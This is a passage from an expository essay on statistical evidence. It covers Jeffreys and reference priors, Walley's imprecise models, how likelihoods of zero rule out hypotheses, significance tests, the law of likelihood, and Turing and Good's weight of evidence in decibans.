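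The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, whose *Theory of Probability* is the classic defence of formal priors, found such a rule. It gives a higher prior density to parts of the scale where a small change in t makes a larger difference to the probabilities of the outcomes. The density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures this sensitivity. For a single trial the information is 1/[t(1 − t)], so the density is proportional to 1/√[t(1 − t)]. If we stretch part of the scale, the density there falls by just enough to keep the probabilities the same. People who apply the rule to t, to t² or to the angle therefore all get the same prior. This prior is flat on Fisher's angle, so Jeffreys's answer to the question about one success is 0.818.

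The main argument for such a rule is consistency. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same prior. Otherwise two scientists with the same background knowledge could see the same experiment and reach very different conclusions without either making a mistake. Titelbaum doubts that this is as bad as it sounds, because good scientists do disagree about how to draw conclusions from experiments.

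Another, practical argument is that the choice of formal prior soon stops mattering much. The table gives the probability that the next trial succeeds.

| Prior | After 1 success in 1 trial | After 9 successes in 17 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on t | 0.667 | 0.526 |
| Jeffreys's | 0.750 | 0.528 |
| Flat on t² | 0.750 | 0.550 |

After 17 trials, few people would care which of these three priors a statistician had used. But all three spread their probability smoothly over the whole range of t, and a prior that concentrated nearly all its probability around 0.9 would still give a very different answer.

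Defenders of formal priors concede that Jeffreys's prior depends on the experiment as well as on t. Suppose the person had planned to repeat the trial until the first success, and the first trial succeeded. The likelihood of each value is t, as before, and she is just as ignorant about t, but the information is now 1/[t²(1 − t)]. Jeffreys's rule therefore gives a different prior, and the posterior probability that t is above 0.5 falls from 0.818 to about 0.707. (The total area under the new prior is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution, although the posterior is.) So the prior can't simply be a description of what she knows about t.

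In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proposed reference priors, the priors that an experiment would be expected to change the most. They therefore depend on the experiment. When several quantities are unknown, the prior also depends on which one the investigator wants to learn about. The philosopher Jon Williamson, whom Tokhadze cites for a recent defence of indifference, would spread belief as evenly as the evidence allows over the basic possibilities that a person's language can express. He accepts that people with different languages may then get different probabilities. In a 1996 survey, the statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman described a view on which statisticians adopt formal priors by agreement, as they do units of length, and the priors do not represent ignorance. On that view a formal prior gives people a common posterior to report, but they have no more reason to believe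 that posterior than they had to believe the prior.

### Intervals of priors

A person who can't justify a single prior may still be able to justify a range. With two hypotheses this is easy to handle, because a higher prior for a always leads to a higher posterior, so she only has to update the two ends. In an example from Halpern and Pucella, the prior is at least 1/100 and the likelihood ratio is 2. The prior odds are at least 1 to 99, the posterior odds are at least 2 to 99, and the posterior is at least 2/101, or about 0.02. (The paper prints 2/11, which would be right for a prior of at least 1/10.)

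Suppose she puts the prior probability that the coin is double-headed between one in a thousand and one in ten. After ten heads the posterior is between 0.506 and 0.991, a range about five times as wide. The ten heads multiplied the odds at both ends by 1,024, so the top odds are still 111 times the bottom odds, but the range has moved from the low probabilities to the middle and upper ones. After ten more heads the range is 0.9990 to 0.99999.

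### Near-ignorance

Walley expected the vacuous prior to have little practical use, and he looked for a set of priors as close as possible to ignorance that would still allow learning. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) explains the two principles that guided him. The symmetry principle is the principle of indifference. Under the embedding principle, the probability of an event should not depend on how finely the other possibilities are divided. Equal probabilities violate the embedding principle, as the fifty designs showed. Walley proved that the vacuous model is the only coherent one that satisfies both principles, and it does not allow any learning.

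His way out was to be vacuous about the next outcome without being vacuous about t. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which he published in 1996, does this with a set of priors that are easy to picture in the case of successes and failures. Each prior acts like a memory of s earlier trials, of which a proportion m succeeded. Everyone in the set has the same s, and m can be any number between 0 and 1. After x successes in n trials, a member's probability that the next trial succeeds is

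(x + sm) / (n + s).

With s = 2 and no trials yet, the probability of success on the next trial is m, so it ranges from 0 to 1 across the set of priors. After 9 successes in 17 trials, it is (9 + 2m)/19, which lies between 9/19 and 11/19, or 0.474 and 0.579. The width of the range has shrunk from 1 to about 0.1, even though m still varies from 0 to 1 across the set.

The set allows learning because it represents less ignorance than it appears to. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2007), in *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, point out that fixing s is already an assumption about t. With s = 2, no member gives a success followed by a failure a probability above 1/6, although a fair coin would give it 1/4. Every member therefore gives a probability of at least 2/3 to the first two trials having the same result, which is a substantial assumption for a set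 meant to represent complete ignorance of the process. The choice of s also affects the conclusion. With s = 1, the range after 9 successes in 17 trials is 0.5 to 0.556, so no member makes a failure more probable than a success, whereas with s = 2 some do.

Piatti and colleagues found a more serious problem, which appears when a record of a trial can be wrong. In their example, t is the proportion of ill people in a population, and a doctor sees test results but not the illness itself. If the test sometimes gives a positive result for a healthy person and a negative result for an ill one, the model's probability that the next person is ill still ranges from 0 to 1 after any number of test results. This holds however small the error rates are, provided they are not zero.

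To see why, suppose a single trial is recorded as a success, and that 1% of successes are recorded as failures and 1% of failures as successes. Take the member of the set with s = 2 and m = 0.0001, which makes a success extremely improbable. If records were always right, this one would raise the probability of another success to about 0.33. But on this member the record is much more likely to be wrong than right, so the probability rises only to about 0.003. It rises even less for members with a smaller m, and the bottom of the range stays at 0. Similarly, a recorded failure can't lower the top of the range.

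With perfect records, one success rules out t = 0 and one failure rules out t = 1, because these values give the observed result a likelihood of zero. The model relies on these zeros, and any chance of error removes them. Even if only one record in a million were wrong, the range would still be 0 to 1 after nine successes in 17 trials, because the set contains every m above 0, including the extremely small values at which all nine successes would be attributed to error. A single flat prior avoids this problem. With a 1% error rate, its probability of another success after one recorded success falls only from 0.667 to 0.663.

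Removing the extreme members restores learning. If m must be between 0.01 and 0.99, one recorded success with a 1% error rate changes the range for the next trial from 0.01–0.99 to 0.17–0.99. But this set is no longer vacuous about the next outcome, and someone has to justify the limits. Piatti and colleagues suggest that researchers should look for models of weak belief that are stronger than near-ignorance, and perhaps give up on satisfying both of Walley's principles in practice.

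## What a likelihood of zero rules out, and what a small one does not

Walley's near-ignorant model could learn only when some values of t gave the observation a likelihood of exactly zero. A likelihood of zero also rules out a hypothesis for someone with an ordinary prior. Suppose one of the ten tosses had landed tails. A double-headed coin gives that sequence a probability of 0, so the hypothesis that the coin is double-headed has a posterior of 0 for every prior below 1. Someone who was 99.9999% sure of that hypothesis and someone who thought it ridiculous must now both give it a probability of 0.

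Halpern and Pucella consider a coin that is either fair or double-headed and is tossed a hundred times. The observation is the number of heads, m. Any number except 100 rules out the double-headed coin. (The paper prints the condition as m > 0, but it should be m ≠ 100.) A fair coin has a probability of only about 8 × 10^-29 of giving 99 heads and one tail, but that result still makes it certain that the coin is fair, because a double-headed coin cannot produce it.

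The exception is a prior of 1. A person with this prior gave the tail zero probability, so P(O) is 0 and she can't update. If she drops the prior, as the convention for credal sets recommends, she has no prior left. She has to change something, such as her prior or her list of hypotheses.

| Prior for "double-headed" | Posterior after ten heads | Posterior after nine heads and a tail |
|---|---|---|
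| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 0.999999 | nearly 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no update |

The zeros in the top row come from the person's opinion. If she gives the double-headed coin a prior of 0, perhaps because she has never heard of one, ten thousand heads in a row will not change her mind. Nothing in the tosses justifies this, and anyone with a higher prior would disagree with her. The other zeros in the last column come from the toss that landed tails, and they are the same for everyone who can update.

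### Improbable observations

A likelihood above zero, however small, does not rule out a hypothesis, because a high enough prior can always make up for it. But people often treat a very small likelihood as if it were zero, following the rule "if a makes O very improbable, and O happens, reject a". Tokhadze gives a counterexample from genetics. Suppose that one person in 10,000 carries a particular allele (a variant of a gene), and two people both turn out to have it. The two hypotheses are that they are siblings (a) and that they are unrelated (b).

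The probability that the first person has the allele is 0.0001 whether or not the two people are siblings. If they are siblings, the probability that the second also has it is about 0.5, so P(O|a) is about 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. If they are unrelated, P(O|b) = 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million. Someone who rejects every hypothesis that gives O a probability below one in a thousand would reject both, although one of them must be true. Someone who applied this rule only to "siblings" would reject it, even though the data favour it over "unrelated" by 5,000 to 1.

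They may still not be siblings. If someone picked them at random from a large city and the prior odds that they were siblings were one to a million, the posterior odds are one to 200.

### Modus tollens with probabilities

Modus tollens is a valid form of argument: if a, then not O; but O; therefore not a. This is how the tail rules out the double-headed coin. The rule is tempting because it resembles modus tollens with probabilities added: if a, then probably not O; but O; therefore probably not a. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that this second form is invalid.

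He compares modus tollens with modus ponens, which goes from "if X, then Y" and "X" to "Y" and does have a probabilistic version. If Y is highly probable given X, and you learn X and nothing else that bears on Y, you should think Y highly probable. The more probable X makes Y, the closer the argument comes to a proof. Modus tollens does not approach proof by degrees in this way, because it fails as soon as any exception is possible.

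In Sober's simplest example, you draw the seven of hearts. The probability of this was 1/52 if the deck was normal and the draw random, but that doesn't make it probable that the deck was abnormal. A much smaller probability wouldn't justify this kind of inference either. Suppose a roulette wheel has a probability of 1/38 of landing on double zero, and it does so 100 times in 3,800 spins. That is exactly the number we should expect, yet the probability of the particular sequence of results is about 1.5 × 10^-201. Any theory that predicts many separate events, each with a little uncertainty, gives a low probability to all of them together. If it gives each of 1,000 independent events a probability of 0.99, the probability of all of them is about 0.00004.

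Sober criticizes the biologist Richard Dawkins for proposing a limit on how much luck a theory of the origin of life may assume. Dawkins would reject any theory that gave life on Earth a probability below one in N, where N is the number of suitable planets (at most 100 billion billion). Sober agrees that the proportion of suitable planets with life is a good guide to the average probability for such a planet, but he sees no reason to assume that Earth's chances were at least average.

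In another counterexample, the alternative hypothesis has a likelihood of zero. Fewer than two US citizens in a million sit in Congress, but nobody else can. If Harold is a member of Congress, he must therefore be a US citizen, even though membership is very improbable for a citizen. An argument modelled on modus tollens would instead conclude that he is probably not a citizen, because a citizen is very probably not a member of Congress. Hosni and Landes (2025) use this standard example against the analogy with modus tollens in *What Follows from all that Data?*

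Hosni and Landes think an ambiguity also helps hide the mistake. "The probability of O given b" sounds like "the probability that b implies O". But in classical logic "if b, then O" is true whenever b is false, so the probability that b implies O depends on the prior probability of b. If the prior probability that a coin is fair were 0.001, the probability of "if the coin is fair, it lands heads ten times" would be above 0.999, although P(O|b) is only about 0.001.

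An observation that is improbable under a hypothesis does not necessarily even lower the hypothesis's probability. Sober borrows an example from Royall, in which a valet brings one of two urns. In one, 2% of the balls are white, and in the other, 0.0001% are. A white ball is improbable with either urn, but it favours the first by 20,000 to 1. Sober concludes that an observation is evidence for or against a hypothesis only in comparison with another hypothesis. He makes an exception for hypotheses that logically imply what will be observed, because if the prediction fails, the hypothesis is false whatever the alternatives.

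### What a significance test does

Critics often say that the significance test, the most common statistical method in many sciences, depends on the bad rule. A researcher starts with a "null hypothesis", for example that a drug has no effect, and rejects it if the data would be sufficiently improbable if it were true. One step in the usual argument, as Hosni and Landes set it out, is that very improbable events do not occur. Fisher's own version was that either something exceptionally rare has happened or the hypothesis is false. Sober accepts this statement but denies that it is evidence against the hypothesis. According to *A logical framework for data-driven reasoning* (2024), even the weaker conclusion that the null hypothesis is unlikely to be true depends on assuming that improbable events normally don't happen.

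The best defence of significance tests is that, when they are done properly, a result does not count as significant merely because it is improbable. Mayo and Hand (2022) make this point in *Statistical significance and its critics*. The researcher must choose a test statistic, a number that measures how far the data depart from the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a departure at least as large as the one observed.

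For the roulette wheel, the statistic could be the number of double zeros. The p-value for 100 of them is about 0.51, so the result gives no reason to doubt the wheel, even though the exact sequence was extremely improbable. The p-value for 130 is about 0.002. Mayo and Hand quote the statisticians David Cox and David Hinkley on why the calculation includes larger departures. If you count this result as evidence against the hypothesis, you must also count any larger departure, so the p-value is the probability that, by that standard, you would mistakenly count a result against a true hypothesis.

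The defenders also don't treat a single small p-value as a refutation. They cite Fisher, who wanted a procedure that would rarely fail to give a significant result. They also cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that reproducible deviations could falsify a statistical hypothesis but isolated rare events could not. *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), from a book by Mayo, explicitly rejects the idea that a low P(O|a) falsifies the hypothesis a.

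Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, goes further and argues that tests serve a separate purpose, which is to show how thoroughly someone has checked a claim for error. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. In her example, 100 measurements of the temperature of a body of water average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true mean were 150, the probability of an average this high would be only about 0.02, so "the mean is above 150" has passed a severe test. If the true mean were 153, the average would be higher than 152 about 84% of the time, so "the mean is above 153" has passed only a very weak test.

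The likelihood ratio favours a mean of exactly 153 over a mean of exactly 150 by about 4.5 to 1. Mayo thinks that such comparisons make it too easy to find evidence for exaggerated claims, because someone can always choose a bad enough rival hypothesis. A likelihoodist can reply that 152 is better supported than either, and that the comparison does not imply that the mean is above 153.

Neither side has to accept the bad rule, and defenders of significance tests can answer the rare-allele case. Mayo and Hand require that a sensible test reject the null hypothesis more often when the alternative is true than when the null is true. A test that rejected "siblings" whenever two people shared the allele would do so once in 20,000 pairs of siblings but only once in 100 million pairs of unrelated people, so it fails this requirement. But the requirement involves an alternative hypothesis, which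 Sober asked for, so it does not help anyone who wants to test "siblings" alone. A p-value also cannot show that a hypothesis is improbable without a prior.

### Zeros that exclude nothing

In the temperature example, a probability of zero does not rule out a hypothesis. Temperature varies continuously, so under the usual bell-shaped distribution the probability that an average is exactly 152, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero whatever the true mean. If that zero ruled out a hypothesis, every measurement would rule out every hypothesis about the mean.

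One solution is to treat the observation as a range, since nobody observes infinitely many decimal places. An average of "152 to the nearest degree" means anything from 151.5 to 152.5, and this range has a positive probability. The other solution is to use the probability density at 152. The probability of a very narrow range around 152 is this density times the width of the range, and the width cancels from the likelihood ratio.

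| What counts as the observation | Likelihood if the mean is 150 | Likelihood if the mean is 153 | Ratio, 153 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 to the nearest degree | 0.061 | 0.242 | 3.99 |
| 152 to the nearest tenth | 0.0054 | 0.0242 | 4.48 |
| Exactly 152, probability | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Exactly 152, density per degree | 0.054 | 0.242 | 4.48 |

If temperature readings follow a normal distribution, no reading can rule out any value of the mean, because the density is never zero. Other continuous models can rule out a hypothesis. If buses come exactly every ten minutes, someone who arrives at a random time can't wait twelve minutes. Waits in a small range around twelve minutes have zero probability on that hypothesis, but a positive probability if buses come every twenty minutes.

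### A misread tail

Observers make mistakes, so suppose that someone who misreads one toss in 1,000, whichever side is up, reports a tail. The observation O is now the report, not the toss itself. If the coin is double-headed, the report must be a mistake, and the probability of getting it is 0.001. If the coin is fair, the probability is 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.001, which is 0.5. The report therefore favours the fair coin by 500 to 1, but does not rule out the double-headed one. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "double-headed" should still think it twice as probable as "fair".

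Misreading changes the answer even more when nine heads are reported along with the tail. Each head favours the double-headed coin by 0.999/0.5, or 1.998, so together they favour it by about 507 to 1. The tail favours the fair coin by 500 to 1. The ten reports combined therefore favour the double-headed coin by a ratio of only about 1.015, whereas with perfect reading the tail would have ruled that coin out.

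A second reported tail would contribute another factor of 500 if the two mistakes would be independent. If the observer has a bad angle on the coin and tends to repeat the same mistake, the second report is weaker evidence.

### What a zero depends on

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists derive a prediction from a hypothesis together with many other assumptions, for example about instruments. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false. In the same way, a tail rules out the combination "the coin is double-headed, nobody swapped it and the observer read it correctly". It rules out the double-headed coin only for someone who is certain of the other two claims.

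*Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* describes how researchers dealt with this problem in the case of kuru, a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contained nucleic acid, the material of genes. Stanley Prusiner's preparations of the agent behind such diseases seemed to contain only protein, and at first he thought he had made a mistake. But treatments that destroy viruses and bacteria, such as ultraviolet light and boiling, failed to destroy the agent, while substances that attack proteins inactivated it. Although it remained logically possible that nucleic acid was involved, the researchers rejected the old belief because they had tested the most plausible ways they could have been wrong.

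*Evidence and Elimination* (2025) proposes treating all scientific refutation as probabilistic rather than as logical contradiction. On this account, data eliminate a model when a rival gives them a much higher probability. This describes the misread tail well, but to decide whether the coin or the observer is to blame, we still need prior probabilities for both explanations. Mayo objects in her chapter that people can adjust those priors to put the blame wherever they like.

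Ruling out one hypothesis also doesn't establish another unless the two are the only possibilities. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his book on evidence and evolution, Sober (2012) describes a "lazy way" to test a favourite hypothesis, which is to refute one competitor and declare the favourite the winner. He accepts this reasoning if the competitor is the only alternative and implies something false, but says that no example in his book meets both conditions.

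Mayo compares two hypotheses about swans, a ("90% of swans are white") and b ("all swans are black"). A single white swan rules out b, so the likelihood ratio of a to b is infinite. If someone looks at ten swans and only three are white, the ratio is still infinite, although "30% of swans are white" makes this result about 30,500 times as probable as a does.

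## Computing a likelihood function and reading it

Someone who observed three white swans in ten and compared only "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black" would miss the hypotheses that fit the observation far better. She can avoid this by computing the likelihood of every possible proportion of white swans, which gives a curve called the likelihood function.

### Nine successes in seventeen trials

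Royall's example is a medical trial. The usual treatment succeeds in about 20% of patients, and researchers hope that a new one will succeed in 80% or more. They give it to 17 patients, and it works for nine. Each hypothesis is a success rate t, the same for every patient, and the patients' results are independent.

The researchers should settle this list of hypotheses before they see the results, because afterwards anyone can write down a hypothesis that fits perfectly. Mayo's *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018) quotes the statistician George Barnard, who said there is always the rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". That hypothesis gives the sequence of results a probability of 1, so its likelihood is more than 127,000 times that of any success rate, but it doesn't help predict later results.

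The next step is to calculate P(O|t) for each rate. A success has a probability of t and a failure a probability of 1 − t, so any particular sequence of nine successes and eight failures has the likelihood

L(t) = t^9 × (1 − t)^8.

If the researchers recorded only the number of successes, O covers all 24,310 sequences with nine successes and is 24,310 times as probable as any one of them. Nine successes then have a probability of 0.185 if t is 0.5 and 0.0021 if t is 0.2. For a single sequence, the two probabilities are 0.0000076 and 0.000000086. The ratio is about 89 either way, so we can drop the 24,310, along with any other factor that is the same for every hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* makes the general point that two observations are equally good evidence if one is 1,000 times as probable as the other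 under every hypothesis.

Since only ratios matter, we can divide the function by its largest value, which occurs at the observed proportion, 9/17 or about 0.53. The result is the relative likelihood, which is 1 for the best-fitting rate and lower for all others.

| Success rate t | Probability of the sequence, in millionths | Relative likelihood | Factor by which 9/17 beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
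| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | 18,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.086 | 0.011 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 0.144 | 6.9 |
| 0.4 | 4.40 | 0.560 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.63 | 0.971 | 1.03 |
| 9/17 | 7.86 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 6.60 | 0.841 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.65 | 0.337 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.344 | 0.044 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |

We compare two rates by dividing one relative likelihood by the other. The likelihood of 0.8, the rate the researchers hoped for, is only 4 times that of 0.2, the old treatment's rate. A success is four times as probable at 0.8 as at 0.2 and a failure is a quarter as probable, so the eight failures cancel eight of the nine successes, leaving a single factor of 4. The likelihood of 0.5 is about 89 times that of 0.2 and about 22 times that of 0.8. If the researchers had compared only 0.2 and 0.8, they would have reported mild support for 0.8 and missed a rate that fits the data much better than either.

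### The law of likelihood

This way of reading the numbers relies on the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation O supports hypothesis a over hypothesis b if and only if P(O|a) is greater than P(O|b), and the ratio of the two measures how strongly. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the law in 1965, and Royall built his theory of evidence on it. The law applies to simple hypotheses that cannot both be true, and overlapping hypotheses raise other problems. Chalom and Prado (2015), in *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm*, trace likelihoodism as a separate school to Hacking's book and to A. W. F. Edwards's *Likelihood* of 1972.

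One argument for the law is that it extends a rule nobody disputes: if b makes O impossible and a does not, then O refutes b but not a. If the observer who reports a tail never misreads a toss, her report rules out a double-headed coin. If she misreads one toss in 1,000, it favours the fair coin by 500 to 1, and if she misreads one in ten, by 5 to 1. If she misreads half of all tosses, she is only guessing, and the ratio is 1. It would be strange if her report were decisive when she never made mistakes but worthless when she misread one toss in a billion.

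The example also suggests why we should use a ratio and not a difference. The two probabilities of a reported tail differ by 0.5 if the reader makes no mistakes, and by 0.499 if the reader makes one mistake in 1,000. The difference hardly changes, although only the perfect reader's report refutes one of the hypotheses.

Another argument comes from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, in which observing O multiplies any prior odds of a against b by the same likelihood ratio.

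The statistician I. J. Good went further in *Weight of Evidence*, arguing that the weight of evidence must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. He assumes that the weight depends only on how probable the evidence is if a is true and if a is false, and that the posterior depends only on this weight and the prior. He rejects measuring evidence by how much it adds to the probability of a. On that measure, evidence that raises a probability from 1/2 to 3/4 is as strong as evidence that raises it from 3/4 to 1, even though the first increase only triples the odds and the second requires proof.

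People who think that hypotheses have prior probabilities can derive the law from Bayes' theorem. Likelihoodists usually deny that hypotheses have them, so they have to adopt the law as an axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But part of the argument from odds still works for them, because they can accept that if someone did have odds, O would change them by this factor, without accepting that anyone should have odds.

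### The rates within a factor of eight

Statisticians often summarise the curve with an interval, since nobody can compare every pair of rates from 0 to 1. The 1/8 likelihood interval contains every rate with a relative likelihood of at least 1/8. In Royall's trial it runs from 0.29 to 0.76. No rate has more than 8 times the likelihood of a rate inside this interval, but the best-fitting rate has more than 8 times the likelihood of any rate outside it.

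The interval excludes both the old treatment's rate of 0.2 and the hoped-for 0.8. Allowing a factor of 32 widens it to 0.23–0.81, which includes 0.8 but still excludes 0.2. More data would narrow the interval. For example, with 90 successes in 170 patients, the 1/8 interval would run from 0.45 to 0.61.

Some rates inside an interval are better supported than others. Both 0.3 and 0.5 are in the 1/8 interval, for example, but the likelihood of 0.5 is almost 7 times that of 0.3. Without a prior, we also can't say how probable it is that the true rate lies inside an interval.

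### How strong is a ratio of 8?

Royall interpreted likelihood ratios by comparing them with draws from an urn whose balls are either all white or half white and half black. Someone draws one ball at a time, putting it back and mixing the balls before the next draw. Each white ball is twice as probable if all the balls are white as if half are, so k white balls in a row favour "all white" over "half white" by 2^k to 1. Three white balls give a ratio of 8 and five give 32. The coin that might be double-headed is the same experiment, with heads in place of white balls. A ratio of 22 falls between the ratios for four and five white balls in a row, so you can judge its strength by imagining those draws and asking yourself how convinced you would be.

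A likelihood ratio can also represent a gambler's winnings. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, describe a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. Suppose she starts with £1 and bets on each patient in Royall's trial at odds that are fair if the success rate is 0.2. If she divides her money between success and failure as though the rate were 0.5, each success multiplies it by 2.5 and each failure by 0.625. After nine successes and eight failures she has about £89, which matches the likelihood ratio of 0.5 to 0.2. She could have bet using the observed rate, 9/17, only if she had happened to choose it beforehand.

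Royall proposed a likelihood ratio of 8 as a benchmark for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence. Critics call these numbers arbitrary, and others have drawn the lines elsewhere. *Log Likelihood Ratios for Common Statistical Tests Using the likelihoodR Package* uses the natural logarithm of the ratio and counts 2 as moderate evidence, 3 as strong and 4 as extremely strong, which correspond to ratios of about 7, 20 and 55. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) describes a ratio of at most 7.5 as "not convincing at all", although 7.5 is close to Royall's benchmark for fairly strong evidence.

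The critics are right that no calculation can tell us which adjective a ratio deserves. But this objection is less serious than the same objection to the 5% significance level, because researchers don't have to do anything different when a ratio reaches 8. They can report a ratio of 7 as 7, and readers can compare it with slightly fewer than three white balls. Chugg and colleagues find that likelihoodists, Bayesians and frequentists all want a measure of evidence that comes in degrees, with no threshold at which something suddenly becomes evidence. An interval needs a cut-off, but researchers can report two intervals or draw the whole curve.

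On this scale, a "significant" result can be weak evidence. Suppose a researcher tests whether a success rate is 1/2 and gets a two-sided p-value of 0.05. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* shows that, unless there are very few trials, the likelihood ratio for any other rate over 1/2 cannot be much more than 6.8. This is below Royall's lower benchmark, even for the rate that fits the data best. In Royall's own trial, the one-sided p-value for a rate of 0.2 is about 0.0026, or 1 in 387, but the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting rate over 0.2 is only 91.

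### Whether a ratio means the same thing everywhere

A harder objection is that a likelihood ratio of 8 might be stronger evidence in one problem than in another. Hacking himself came to think so. In a 1972 review of Edwards's book, he imagined capturing an enemy tank at random and finding the serial number 2176 on its engine. The numbers start at 1. If the enemy made N tanks, the probability of capturing this one is 1/N if N is at least 2,176, and 0 if N is smaller. The best-supported total is therefore exactly 2,176, and its likelihood ratio against 3,000 is 3,000/2,176, or about 1.38.

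Suppose someone measures the width of a grating, with normally distributed errors. If her measurement exactly matches one hypothesis about the width and is 0.8 standard errors from another, the likelihood ratio is again 1.38. Hacking was not inclined to say that the relative support was exactly the same in the two cases.

Vieland agrees with him in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2016). She compares the likelihood ratio with a thermometer marked only in units of volume. Volume is related to temperature, but we can't calculate temperature from it without knowing the pressure. She thinks the strength of evidence likewise depends on at least two measurable quantities, and that the ratio for two simple hypotheses is only one number. Mayo asks a similar question in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*: "Is 22 a lot? Is 4 small?" She would answer by working out how often ratios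 that large occur under various hypotheses.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem is a good reply to Hacking. If one person starts with even odds between the two tank totals, and another starts with even odds between the two widths, both finish with odds of 1.38 to 1. In this sense the evidence is equally strong. But the full likelihood functions are very different. The serial number rules out every total below 2,176 but is only weak evidence about the larger ones, and even a total of a million has a likelihood only 460 times smaller than the maximum. For the grating, the likelihood falls on both sides of the measurement without ruling out any width. I suspect that this difference accounts for much of Hacking's reluctance. It is a reason to look at the whole function, but not to think that the ratio for a given pair is wrong.

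The reply is weaker if the person making it insists that hypotheses never have odds. She can still appeal to the urn example, and Vieland notes that Royall was almost the only likelihoodist to defend the ratio as comparable across applications.

### Combining independent observations

We could multiply the ratios for the ten heads together because the tosses were independent under both hypotheses. In general, two observations O₁ and O₂ are independent under a if learning O₁ would not change the probability of O₂ for someone who knew that a was true. In that case

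P(O₁ and O₂|a) = P(O₁|a) × P(O₂|a).

If the same holds for b, the likelihood ratio for both observations together is the product of the separate ratios.

Suppose a second hospital tries the new treatment on 17 patients and has eight successes. Its results favour a success rate of 0.2 over 0.8 by 4 to 1, which exactly cancels the first hospital's 4 to 1 in the other direction. But each hospital's results favour 0.5 over both 0.2 and 0.8. The first hospital's results favour 0.5 over 0.2 by about 89 to 1 and the second's by about 22 to 1, so together they favour 0.5 over 0.2 by about 1,970 to 1.

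When we combine data sets by multiplying likelihood ratios, each ratio must compare the same two hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads twice in ten tosses, and then four times in another ten. The best-fitting probability of heads for the first ten tosses is 0.2, and its likelihood is 6.9 times that of 0.5. For the second ten it is 0.4, and its likelihood is 1.2 times that of 0.5. The product, about 8.4, isn't the ratio of any single hypothesis to 0.5. For all 20 tosses the best-fitting value is 0.3, and its likelihood is only 5.2 times that of 0.5.

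Vieland considers this a serious defect in using the highest ratio to measure the strength of evidence. Both sets of tosses suggest that the coin is biased towards tails, yet the second set lowers the highest ratio from 6.9 to 5.2. A likelihoodist can answer that the support for each particular value has changed correctly. After the first ten tosses, 0.2 had the highest likelihood, 6.9 times that of 0.5. The four heads in the next ten tosses favour 0.5 over 0.2 by about 2.3 to 1, so the ratio of 0.2 to 0.5 falls to about 3.0. But Vieland wants a single number for the strength of the evidence that the coin is biased, and this answer doesn't provide one.

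### Good's weight of evidence

Adding is often easier than multiplying, so people take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which Good calls the weight of evidence. The weights of independent observations add up, and evidence for b against a has a negative weight. Good also used the term for hypotheses that are not simple, but then the ratio depends on priors as well as likelihoods.

In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979) describes how Alan Turing used these logarithms to break German codes. Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. The codebreakers entered the weights on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so Turing called the unit a ban. One ban is a factor of 10, and a deciban, a tenth of a ban, is a factor of about 1.26, or roughly 5 to 4. Good thought a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that people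 could perceive. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already called the logarithm "weight of evidence" in 1878, but Turing did not know this.

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so it adds about 3 decibans in favour of "loaded". Any other result is 4/5 as probable, so it subtracts about 1. If 20 throws include ten sixes, the total is about 30 − 10 = 20 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 100 (110 without rounding). Turing also noticed that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative. Each throw of this die adds on average about 0.36 decibans in favour of "loaded" if the die is loaded, and 0.31 in favour of "fair" if it is fair.

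Logarithms to base 2 give weights in bits, and one white ball from Royall's urn provides exactly one bit of evidence. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, three clues have weights of −1, 2 and 1 bits. Their total of 2 bits turns even odds into 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | White balls in a row (bits) | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine successes in 17, for 0.8 over 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 6.0 |
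| Royall's lower benchmark | 8 | 3 | 9.0 |
| Nine successes in 17, for 0.5 over 0.8 | 22 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Royall's higher benchmark | 32 | 5 | 15.1 |
| The positive test, for disease over health | 47.5 | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| Nine successes in 17, for 0.5 over 0.2 | 89 | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| Ten sixes in 20 throws, for "loaded" over "fair" | 110 | 6.8 | 20.4 |
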